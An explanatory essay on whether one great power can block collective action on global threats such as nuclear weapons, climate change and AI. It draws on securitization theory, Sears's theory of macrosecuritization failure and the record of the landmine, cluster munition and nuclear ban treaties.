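# Can one great power block collective action on a global threat? The arguments and the historical record

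## Terms of the question: global threats, securitization and great powers

A global threat is a danger that could do catastrophic harm in every country, wherever it starts. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and severe climate change are the standard examples, and many researchers and officials now add advanced artificial intelligence. There is no world government, so states have to deal with these dangers themselves, by negotiating treaties, banning weapons, sending inspectors or cutting emissions. They have been trying since 1946, when the new United Nations took up the control of atomic energy. Some attempts worked, many failed, and a few produced treaties that states signed and then broke.

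A few states matter far more than the rest to collective action on global threats, because they own most of the warheads, burn much of the fuel or host the leading laboratories. Scholars of international relations call the strongest states great powers. Some theorists hold that states act to protect humanity only when all the great powers agree, which would mean that any one of them can stop the others. This claim can be tested mostly against the historical record, but only once "threat", "great power" and "stop" have fixed meanings, and all three are harder to define than they seem.

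### How a danger becomes a security issue

Securitization is the process by which an audience accepts that something threatens survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction for students, explains it by contrasting terrorism with road deaths. Far more people die on the roads each year than in terrorist attacks, yet since September 11, 2001 governments have treated terrorism as an emergency and road deaths as a routine matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what is now called the Copenhagen School, gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book.

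Terrorism shows how securitization works. Someone with authority, such as a president or a minister, declares that something's survival is threatened. The thing said to be in danger and to have a claim to survive is called the referent object; after the 2001 attacks, it was the nation and its way of life. An audience, which may be the voters, the legislature or other officials, then has to accept the claim. Until it does, the speaker has made only what the Copenhagen School calls a "securitizing move". Once it does, the government can take measures the audience would otherwise have resisted, such as suspending civil rights, conducting mass surveillance and fighting wars abroad. Road deaths don't start this process. Ministers argue over speed limits and crash barriers, the money comes out of the normal budget, and nobody proposes emergency powers.

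Securitization theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, and it leaves open whether they are right. Even when people accept that a threat exists, the measures taken against it may not work. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a study of how China has used and responded to securitizing language, calls securitization "neither necessary nor sufficient" for actual security. In the war on terror, for example, the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies that terrorism threatened everyone, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of its power.

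### Securitization on behalf of humanity

The referent object is usually a nation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the Copenhagen School's explanation that states easily cast one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for claims about a threat to the whole world. They then ask whether the school overlooked securitization above the level of states, which they call macrosecuritization.

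Their concept is broad. As Vuori sets it out, the referent object has to be larger than a nation or region, but it need not be humanity. It can be an ideology open to all, such as Marxism; a group that claims superior rights over everyone else, as in Nazism; or an international institution such as state sovereignty. Only a fourth category covers physical threats to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Buzan and Wæver proposed four historical cases: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The Cold War shows that a larger referent object does not necessarily bring states together, since each camp claimed to defend a way of life for all mankind against the other.

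For global threats, the relevant sense is therefore the narrower one, in which the referent object is all of humanity. In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued for a security policy built on this sense and warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. A government that regards the atomic bomb as a threat to everyone (humanity securitization) has a reason to seek shared restraint, while one that regards the enemy's bomb as the threat (national securitization) has a reason to build more of its own.

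When an audience inside a state accepts that something is a threat, the effects can be immediate, since most legal systems let officials take special powers in a national emergency. Vuori points out that international declarations of a climate emergency recognise a threat and stress its seriousness but give no official any new power. Action therefore depends on decisions by those who already have power, including the great powers.

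Scholars also disagree about whether any attempt at macrosecuritization has succeeded. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded so far, although Buzan and Wæver count both as cases of macrosecuritization. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Buzan and Wæver treat acceptance as a matter of degree, so a claim can be widespread and influential without having succeeded.

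### Who counts as a great power

The easiest definition of a great power to apply is legal. It covers the five states with permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which has a formal veto over the Council's substantive decisions. But this list goes back to the settlement of 1945 and leaves out Germany, Japan and India.

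Most scholars instead define a great power by its economic and military weight, but they set different thresholds. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) collects several of these definitions. For John Mearsheimer, a great power must be able to "put up a serious fight" in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state in the world. Nuno Monteiro sets a higher threshold, requiring a great power to be able to sustain operations, unaided, in a region other than its own, at a level similar to the strongest state's.

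Lind herself works backwards from the great powers on which historians largely agree for 1820 to 1990. She compares each with the leading state of its day, decade by decade, and finds the range that contains the middle half of these comparisons. The bottom of that range is the threshold.

| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Middle half of past great powers | Median | China |
|---|---|---|---|
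| GDP | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

The second measure corrects for countries that are large but poor. China's economy is bigger than America's once Lind adjusts for prices, but its output per head is a little over a quarter as high, so its combined score is 36 percent of America's. China clears every threshold. Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers, but their military spending is 5 and 7 percent of the American figure. India is near the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending. Russia just reaches the range on the combined economic measure and falls short on both military ones. Lind adds that it has been unable to defeat Ukraine. That leaves the United States and China as the only great powers.

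The method is less reliable for borderline cases. If the range covers the middle half of past cases, about a quarter of them fall below it on any given measure. Some states that historians call great powers would have failed the test in some decades, so the conclusion about Russia is less certain than the one about Japan. Others who count great powers by capabilities get different totals. Mearsheimer holds that both China and Russia had qualified by about 2017, though one critic, in a letter to *International Security* about his essay, disputes his conclusion that the world now has three or more great powers. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, which gives most weight to the ability to project military force worldwide, ranks only the United States at the top.

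Sears proposed a different kind of test in 2021. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute written after Sears's death, phrases it as "who can destroy the world?" Sears measured eight leading states by their capacity to endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Only the United States, Russia and China passed.

This test suits the subject better than a count of soldiers, but it settles part of the question by definition. If a great power is a state that can endanger all of humanity, then a great power that refuses to give up that capacity leaves humanity in danger, and no historical evidence could show otherwise. It is still an open question whether its refusal also keeps other states from signing a treaty or reducing the danger.

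Whether Russia counts as a great power depends on the definition. Suppose the United States and China agree to limit a dangerous technology, most other countries join, and Russia stays out. By permanent seats or Sears's test, one great power has refused. By Lind's thresholds, every great power has agreed, and Russia's absence is the same sort of problem as India's would be. If the agreement then succeeds, it counts against the theory of the single blocking power under the first two definitions and is irrelevant to it under the third. Analysts may therefore be tempted to choose a definition afterwards that excludes the dissenter. A fair test has to fix the list of great powers before looking at the outcome. For Sears's own theory, that list is his three states.

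### What a refusal can stop

Saying that a state "blocked action" can mean different things. One is that it stopped governments from reaching a shared view that a danger threatens everyone. According to Rendall's *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, governments had no such shared view in the late 1940s, because Truman was only half persuaded that the atomic bomb threatened everyone and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Rendall also distinguishes two meanings of "existential threat", a danger to the future of all humanity and a danger that calls for extraordinary measures. Two governments can agree that a threat is existential in one sense but disagree about the other.

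Or the refusal may have stopped the adoption of a measure, such as a treaty text or a resolution. A state can support such a measure for its own reasons, even if it does not share other states' recognition of the threat. Vuori searched Chinese leaders' statements and military doctrine for the argument that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity and did not find it, yet China opposes nuclear weapons and promotes their abolition.

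An adopted treaty becomes binding only after it enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified it, and sometimes only when particular states have. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1996, has still not entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

The danger itself can also persist while a treaty against it remains in force. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield reasonably asks whether the convention should count as a success. Conversely, a danger may shrink while one great power stays outside the agreement, if enough other states restrain themselves.

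A formal veto can stop a treaty from being adopted or entering into force. To keep the danger itself at its old level, a state needs a material block, which means continuing the dangerous activity or leaving all other states with too much to lose from restraint. It can do this without a vote, even if it has signed the treaty.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only harmful

Three claims about great powers are easy to run together:

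- Success requires the agreement of every great power.
- One great power's refusal is enough to cause failure.
- One great power's refusal makes failure likelier.

If collective action on a global threat can succeed only when every great power agrees, then a single great power can make it fail by refusing. This holds for any number of great powers and any kind of threat, so a theorist who says that great-power consensus is necessary cannot also treat a lone refusal as an obstacle that the other powers could overcome.

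The argument depends on "agreement" meaning the agreement of all the great powers. If there are three and any two are enough, one can refuse without preventing success. "Success" must also mean the same thing throughout. Even if the danger cannot fall unless every great power cooperates, it doesn't follow that one of them can keep a treaty from being adopted. The argument does not hold in reverse without a further assumption, because a state can withhold agreement without refusing, as when it abstains. If abstention does no harm, one refusal could prevent success even though unanimous agreement was never required.

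None of this makes agreement *sufficient* for success. The Soviet Union agreed to the ban on biological weapons.

The third claim, that success is less likely when one great power refuses than when all of them agree, is much weaker. A single clear success against the will of a great power disproves the first two claims, but the third can be true even if states often succeed despite a refusal. Testing the third claim requires comparing how often attempts succeed with and without a refusal, and the number of attempts is small. The count is also biased, since governments may never propose a measure that they expect a great power to reject.

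Failures are harder to interpret than successes. When a great power refuses and the attempt collapses, the facts fit all three claims, but they also fit the possibility that the refusal made no difference. Blaming the refusal requires showing that, without it, states would have adopted the measure and the measure would have worked. Other governments may have had their own objections and been glad to let another state refuse first.

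## The view that one great power's refusal is enough

The argument that one great power can block collective action starts from the absence of a world government. Scientists, campaigners, small states and the UN Secretary-General can warn that a danger threatens everyone, but none of them can force an army to dismantle its warheads or a government to close a laboratory.

The great powers fill this gap both as the speakers that other governments find hardest to ignore and as the main audience, because they own most of what humanity would have to give up. A physicist who wants to abolish nuclear weapons could win over a hundred other governments and still have to persuade the United States, Russia and China.

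The argument then needs a premise about what a great power can do alone. Suppose three states have large nuclear arsenals and two of them want to scrap theirs. If the third refuses, its warheads alone may be enough for a catastrophe. The other two also have a strong reason to keep their weapons until it disarms too, because otherwise they would face an armed rival without them. If they do, the refusal preserves all three arsenals. Much of the argument depends on this effect on the other states, which is strongest for weapons that states build against one another.

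If all this is right, action on a global threat needs the agreement of every great power, and one refusal ends it.

Even a brief refusal may be enough. Rendall's article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how dangerous technologies become permanent, using the atomic bomb as its example. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall explains the bomb's history through the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, they have built institutions around it that make it hard to remove. A great power that refuses controls in the first few years might therefore prevent them for decades, even if a later government regrets the decision.

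### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Sears developed the fullest version of this argument in a doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Some later writers date it to 2023, but Sears defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles's *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (2023). The university's student profile, *Sears, Nathan*, lists the dissertation under a different title, *International Politics and the "Survival of Humanity"*, apparently an earlier one.

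Sears argues that states so often fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind because two security narratives, humanity securitization and national securitization, compete for the attention of each great power. The great powers can reach a consensus when the humanity narrative prevails, but they put their own strength ahead of addressing the common danger when the national one does.

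Three variables decide which narrative wins:

- **The stability of the distribution of power.** If one state is catching up with another, both have more reason to worry about what a limit would do to their relative position. A declining power may fear that the limit will lock in its losses, and a rising one that it will lock in its inferiority.
- **The power and interests of domestic actors.** Scientists, generals, companies and officials all try to persuade the state, and they don't have equal access to it. Many of the physicists who campaigned for control of atomic energy did so after the wartime bomb project had ended, when they had lost much of their influence.
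- **The beliefs of political leaders.** Two leaders with the same advisers and the same rival can still disagree about which danger is worse. Truman's half-belief in a threat to everyone is an example.

Macrosecuritization fails, in Sears's account, when these conditions lead the great powers to fear "the Other" more than the threat they share.

Two of the variables operate largely inside governments, so a new president or a well-connected ministry can start a refusal. This makes consensus fragile. If three great powers each had an even chance of settling on the humanity narrative, and decided independently, the chance of all three doing so would be only one in eight. In practice, governments react to one another. One state's turn to national securitization gives its rivals a reason to follow, while visible restraint may reassure them, so both agreement and disagreement should tend to spread.

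Sears's summary of the dissertation describes great-power consensus or rivalry as "the central dynamic" behind success and failure, and adds that the great powers "collectively shape" the outcome. It does not say that a single refusal is enough. A central cause is weaker than a necessary condition, because other causes can sometimes outweigh it. To conclude that one refusal is enough, a reader must also assume that success is impossible without consensus and that consensus must include every great power. Both are natural readings of Sears, but someone could accept the whole theory of competing narratives and reject either one.

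### The ten attempts

Sears applies the theory to ten attempts to win recognition of a threat to humanity and treats four as at least partly successful. Three of the ten get long case studies.

| Attempt | Great powers agreed? | Long case study |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No | 1942–1946 |
| Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | – |
| Biological weapons | Yes | 1968–1972 |
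| Ozone hole | Yes | – |
| Nuclear winter | Yes | – |
| Global warming | No | – |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No | – |
| Artificial intelligence | No | 2014 onwards |
| Climate emergency | No | – |
| Biodiversity loss | No | – |

Nuclear winter is the prediction that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

In the table, every success came with great-power agreement and every failure without it, as the theory predicts. But the ten attempts cover only six separate dangers, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The table's coding of success is also generous by some standards. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* holds that no attempt on nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, which would leave only two of the table's four successes, the ozone hole and biological weapons.

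The nuclear cases also suggest a different explanation for the pattern. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them, so the great powers had to give up little. International control of atomic energy or outright prohibition would have required them to give up much more. Perhaps great powers agree to measures that require little sacrifice from them, and such measures also tend to succeed. If so, agreement and success would go together even if agreement did little to cause success.

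A defender of Sears can answer that how much a government expects to lose by giving up the bomb depends partly on how it sees the threat. A government that thinks the bomb endangers everyone may see abolition as a gain in safety, while one that thinks only of its rival sees the loss of a weapon. This reply is fair, and it supports the use of long case studies, because only a close look at what leaders said and wrote, rather than a table of outcomes, can show whether the narrative changed their estimate of the loss.

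The claim that a single refusal is enough is also hard to test, because few cases on the list involve exactly one great power refusing. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, so that failure is evidence about what happens when all the great powers refuse. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity comes closer, since nearly every country joined and the United States signed but never ratified it. But species have kept disappearing in countries that did join, and it is hard to see how American ratification alone would have saved them.

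In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace the failures less to rivalry than to the way modern states think about time. The system of sovereign states, they argue, rests on the assumption that humanity will continue indefinitely. A warning that nuclear weapons or climate change could end humanity contradicts that assumption, so officials working within the system tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. They find this habit in the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. If they are right, replacing a hostile government with a friendly one would achieve less than Sears's theory implies, because the friendly one would share the habit.

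Rendall offers a more mundane explanation, which is that the living get most of the benefit of nuclear weapons while later generations bear much of the risk. The weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence ever fails, the war will be far worse. In *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, though most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt they could do nothing about it. Politicians with only a few years in office have similar reasons to put the problem off.

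Sears's theory could explain some of this, because public indifference weakens the domestic actors who speak for humanity, but it can't explain all of it. A government may postpone action on a distant danger even when it fears no rival, and if all the great powers do so at once, one power's refusal doesn't explain the delay.

### The circularity objection

The theory's most serious logical problem is its definition of failure. For Sears, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents an issue as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary action, but does not bring about a response by states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". An inadequate response is therefore part of the definition of failure. The claim that macrosecuritization failure *causes* an inadequate response is circular and does not explain why states responded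 inadequately.

Sears has a good reply to the objection that the argument is true by definition. The interesting claim is about what causes the failure, and the proposed causes are separate from the failure itself. Historians can find out, without knowing how the negotiations ended, whether the balance of power was shifting, which advisers influenced the president and what leaders wrote in private. The claim that rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union led to the failure of atomic control could therefore have turned out to be false.

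The reply works only if researchers also judge consensus without looking at the result, which is difficult. Consensus means that the great powers agree both that a threat exists and that it demands extraordinary measures. The most convincing evidence that a government believed this is that it took the measures. A researcher who sees a weak response may therefore conclude that there was never a consensus, and then cite its absence to explain the weak response. To avoid this, researchers would have to code consensus from documents that predate the outcome, preferably with a second reader who doesn't know the theory.

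The definition also awkwardly combines recognition of the threat with action against it. Governments might burn much less coal because solar power had become cheaper, without ever accepting that climate change threatened human survival. The campaign to securitize the climate would then have failed in the ordinary sense, even though the danger had fallen. It is unclear how to classify this case under Sears's wording, because the response would be sufficient but the campaigners would not have brought it about.

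This matters for the claim that a single refusal is enough. If a great power had refused to recognise the threat, anyone who counted the lack of agreement as the failure would attribute to that refusal an effect it did not have.

### Biological weapons and missile defence

In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield raises two objections to how Sears chose and coded his cases. One concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, which Sears counts as an agreement among the great powers. Belfield points out that the Soviet programme that followed was the only biological weapons programme ever to approach the destructive capacity of nuclear weapons. If the aim was to protect humanity from biological weapons, Sears may have three successes rather than four.

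The case study's dates partly explain the coding. The study ends in 1972, when the convention opened for signature. By then, the great powers on both sides of the Cold War had agreed to a ban, so the case is a success if judged as an attempt to get a treaty.

A defender of the theory might even welcome Belfield's correction, because the Soviet government signed in public and refused in secret. On this reading, a great power without a real commitment prolonged the danger. That is a better fit than Sears's own coding for the view that one refusal is enough. But the argument becomes circular again if consensus counts as real only when states later keep their word, because every broken treaty would then confirm the theory. The defence needs evidence from 1972 or earlier that Soviet leaders never accepted the ban, and some reason to think that the other powers could not have protected themselves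 while the Soviet Union cheated.

Belfield's other example is a success that Sears left out, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited the systems they could build to shoot down each other's missiles. The reasoning was that a side able to shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and that the other would build more missiles to get through the shield. Belfield calls international control of these systems an excellent example of great-power consensus and cooperation.

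Adding this case to the list doesn't weaken the claim that success requires consensus, since the two governments did agree. It fits less well with the other half of the theory, because each side accepted limits largely to protect its own ability to retaliate, a strongly national motive. If rivals can restrain themselves while still seeing each other as the enemy, the triumph of national securitization need not prevent agreement.

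Sears could reply that the treaty dealt with a narrower problem. It made a nuclear war between the two powers less tempting but left them enough weapons to fight one, and it lasted only until the United States withdrew in 2002. Such deals may last only while national interests match, whereas a shared belief in a threat to humanity could survive a change in the military balance. This is plausible, but four partial successes are weak evidence for it.

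Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, makes national interest part of the solution. Lewis-Jones shares Sears's commitment to humanity's survival and argues for abolishing nuclear weapons, but holds that states will act on that commitment only if they frame it in terms of their own national security. The two aims overlap because a nuclear war severe enough to end civilisation would also end the states that fought it. Lewis-Jones wants to replace the idea of security against an enemy with security together with would-be adversaries.

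On this account, Sears draws the contest between the narratives too sharply. A president doesn't have to choose between the nation and humanity if abolishing a weapon protects both. To explain why nuclear states don't already see it this way, Lewis-Jones turns to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A country that has long thought of itself as a nuclear power may feel that disarmament threatens its identity, even if disarming would make it physically safer. So a great power might refuse to disarm without any well-founded fear of a rival, and a treaty that removed the rival's weapons might not change its mind.

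### What kind of veto a great power has

The argument so far treats a great power's objection as a vote, but securitization scholars sometimes use "veto" more loosely. Floyd explains in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde took the idea of "veto actors" from Porter and Brown's 1991 study of environmental politics. That study distinguished between actors who lead on protecting the environment, those who support the leaders, and those who veto their efforts. A veto actor in this sense is anyone who opposes a securitization, which they can do by "contesting or ignoring" it, without any legal power to block it.

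The word "veto" is misleading if it suggests that opposition always succeeds. Many scholars have come to treat the audience as almost a formal veto holder, whose acceptance is necessary for securitization. Floyd disagrees. The audience is the people leaders address when they declare a threat, both those they warn for causing it and those they promise to protect, and leaders often override its objections. During the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, many people in the affected areas strongly opposed emergency measures meant to protect them. Floyd argues that a state's duty of care may require it to go ahead despite such opposition.

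Others may also object on behalf of people the measures would protect or restrict. Floyd calls them functional actors and sorts them into roles that include gatekeepers, rebels, champions and communities of experts. Scientists can give a securitization legitimacy or take it away, but their disapproval doesn't stop a determined government.

This disagreement about audiences affects how much one power's refusal matters. If a securitization needs its audience's acceptance, and the great powers are the audience for threats to humanity, then one power's refusal is nearly enough to block it. If Floyd is right, the other powers can declare the emergency anyway and act on it, though the dissenter's opinion would still be an obstacle of uncertain size.

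A great power differs from a village under quarantine. It belongs to the humanity that others want to protect, but it may also be what Floyd calls a "threatener", a source of the danger, and it is one of the few actors able to carry out the remedy. A government can enforce a quarantine with police, but nobody can send police to remove the warheads of the United States or Russia. The refusal therefore gets its force from the absence of a world authority and the refuser's ability to keep the danger going, both of which are in the original argument, and much less from the great power's place in the audience.

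A great power's ability to block collective action probably varies from one threat to the next. A state with thousands of nuclear warheads can do a great deal to frustrate nuclear disarmament, whatever other governments declare. If it objects to a ban on something it neither makes nor uses, it has far less power to stop the ban, and the others may go ahead.

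## The view that willing states can act without a great power

Since the 1990s, groups of mostly small and middle-sized states have written treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and the prosecution of war crimes while the United States, Russia and China stayed outside. Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, calls such treaties a puzzle for the main theories of international relations, which treat the missing states as the ones that matter most. Stefan Brem and Kendall Stiles had already collected similar cases in *Cooperating without America* (2009), which covers "non-hegemonic regimes", meaning international rules that states create and run without the leading power. An older theory holds that cooperation needs one dominant state to pay for it and enforce it, which implies that such regimes should be rare.

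On this view, a great power's absence may do harm, but willing states can still adopt a treaty and change their own conduct, and the treaty will slowly change the conduct of the absent states too.

### How a treaty can affect states that reject it

Many arms talks run by consensus, which gives every participant a formal veto, but only in that forum. States that want a stronger text can hold a conference elsewhere, invite whoever accepts the aim and settle disputes by vote. The great power can attend and risk being outvoted, or stay away. In either case it keeps its weapons but can no longer formally veto the text.

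When only willing states negotiate a treaty, they don't have to add exceptions to keep a reluctant government in the talks, so the rules can be short and strict, though the treaty will have fewer members. They can also avoid the nuclear test ban's problem by letting the treaty enter into force after a set number of ratifications by any states.

The political scientist Richard Price explained how such a treaty might reach states that never signed it. Price traced the taboo on chemical weapons in a 1997 book and turned to landmines in a 1998 article, *Reversing the Gun Sights*. The process starts when campaigners attach a new demand to a rule that people already accept, which Price calls grafting. Armies are supposed to spare civilians, and a buried mine can kill a child as easily as a soldier, so a government that accepts the rule has trouble defending the mine. The burden of proof then moves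 from critics, who had to show why armies should give up an ordinary weapon, to officials, who now have to show in public why they need it. Once enough states have given the weapon up, using it marks a government as disreputable, whether or not it signed the treaty.

Stigma of this sort can work without the consent of the state it affects, but only if that state's government cares what voters or allies think. A government that fears losing a war may care much less.

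Allies and markets can give the stigma practical consequences. Members of the landmine treaty promise not to help anyone do what it bans, so an American commander in a joint operation can't count on a member's troops to carry or lay mines. Manufacturers lose customers, and some banks and pension funds sell their shares in them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, as orders fell and export approvals became hard to get. It did so even though the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States had also just halted deliveries to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen.

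Finally, a state that refuses at first can join later. China denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and joined it in 1992. If a treaty is already working, a new government can join it without having to restart abandoned talks.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

The treaty against landmines is a good test of the mechanisms by which willing states might act without a great power, because it has been in force since 1999 and campaigners have carefully counted its effects. It cannot show that states will act together on a threat to humanity as a whole, since landmines don't pose one.

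In 1995 and 1996, governments tried to tighten the rules on mines within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. They agreed on technical standards and limits on use, but not on a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year and sign a ban. Negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea. It left when it failed to get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

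All three great powers on Sears's list stayed out of the treaty, as did India and Pakistan. Britain and France joined, so the great powers split if the term means the permanent members of the Security Council. On either definition, more than one great power refused to join, and the treaty was still adopted and entered into force.

ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) sets out the Mine Ban Treaty's strict obligations. Members must stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines at once, destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 166 members and 31 states outside the treaty. Ninety-four members had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Clearance has gone less well, and 26 of the 32 members with current deadlines have been clearing mines for 20 years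 or more.

More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines. The Monitor now lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing the mines, while the other eight have not yet ruled out future production.

The three great powers have behaved very differently outside the treaty:

| Non-member | Use of anti-personnel mines | Production |
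|---|---|---|
| United States | One mine between the 1991 Gulf War and the end of 2025 | None; not on the Monitor's list |
| China | None reported from mid-2024 to October 2025 | On the list, but not known to be active |
| Russia | Extensive, in Ukraine since 2022 | Apparently active |

The American record is the best evidence for stigma. According to the Stimson Center, the United States last deployed these mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, except for a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002, and it issued seven different landmine policies after 1996. It probably would not have revisited the question so often if it had thought the treaty irrelevant. The United States was also one of the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024, alongside Germany and the European Union. In a 2017 book, Bower found a similar pattern elsewhere. According to *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of the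 book in E-International Relations, several non-members have partly adapted to the ban and support a complete prohibition at some point in the future.

Mines are still a danger. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running. In 2024, improvised mines caused the largest share of casualties, and armed groups were laying mines in ten member states. American and Chinese signatures would have done little about either problem, though this argument does not extend to Russia's mines.

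### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on December 27, 2025. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reports in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) that no member had left before. Lebanon joined over the same period, leaving the treaty with 162 members.

In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, the Finnish foreign ministry said that Russia's war against Ukraine had "profoundly changed" the security of Finland and Europe. Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to make mines again. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) cites reports that Finland and Lithuania also plan to supply them to Ukraine, and FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, notes Polish talk of stockpiling up to one million mines.

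Ukraine, still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot withdraw. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members, meeting in Geneva that December, rejected Ukraine's suspension outright but said only that they regretted other countries' withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

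Supporters of the treaty can point out that for more than a quarter of a century no state left over Russia's refusal to sign. The five states that are leaving or have left acted after Russia had invaded a neighbour and mined it heavily, and all five lie next to or near Russia. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. The leavers gave six months' notice, gave their reasons and, in Finland's case, declared a continuing commitment to the treaty's humanitarian aims, as governments do when a weapon still carries a stigma.

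Even so, the members with the most to fear from a great power outside the Mine Ban Treaty were the ones that left, as the theory of the material block predicts. Russia didn't need a vote to make restraint look too dangerous to its neighbours. The effect was regional and probably came more from Russia's invasion of Ukraine than from its failure to sign the treaty. If Russia had joined in 1997 and invaded anyway, few Baltic governments would have trusted it to honour the ban.

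### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

In 2008, supporters of the mine ban used the same method to produce the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It bans weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which fail to explode and remain on the ground like mines. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. The war in Ukraine weakened restraint here too. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in March 2025.

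The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applied the model to a threat to humanity. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted, and the treaty entered into force in 2021. It bans its members from possessing, testing, hosting or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state rejects it, including China, which supports abolition in principle.

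Supporters can point to some effects of the treaty. It created a general ban on nuclear weapons, the only weapons of mass destruction that had lacked one. Members must also help people harmed by nuclear tests, an issue that Kazakhstan and Kiribati, both former test sites, have taken up. ABP, the pension fund for Dutch civil servants, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had cast the only vote against the treaty.

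The American government took the possible effect on its allies seriously. In 2016 it sent NATO members a paper urging them to vote against even starting negotiations, on the grounds that a ban could undermine deterrence and hamper military cooperation. In 2018 the five permanent members of the Security Council evidently thought it worth declaring jointly that the treaty did not bind them and was not contributing to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states that never signed a treaty.

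There is no sign that any nuclear-armed state has given up warheads because of the nuclear ban treaty, and no NATO member has joined it. The comparison with landmines helps explain why. States that joined the mine ban owned tens of millions of mines, and many had minefields on their own land, so they could reduce the danger by keeping their promises. The nuclear ban's members had no warheads to destroy, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. The ban therefore depends almost entirely on stigma influencing the governments that own the weapons. That may still happen, since the treaty is young, but nobody has yet shown that it has.

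### The objection that great powers give up only what they don't need

Sceptics explain American restraint on mines more simply, arguing that the United States has better ways to stop an army. When the Obama administration narrowed its policy in 2014, Just Security observed that the country had not seen a need for these mines in more than two decades. If that fully explains the restraint, stigma played no part in it, and the mine ban offers no lessons for weapons that great powers value.

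One reply, which Price's work suggests, is that an army's need for a weapon depends partly on the argument about it, because officials who have to defend a weapon in public start funding alternatives. In 2014 the office of the Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff still called landmines "a valuable tool", but said it was working towards a substitute.

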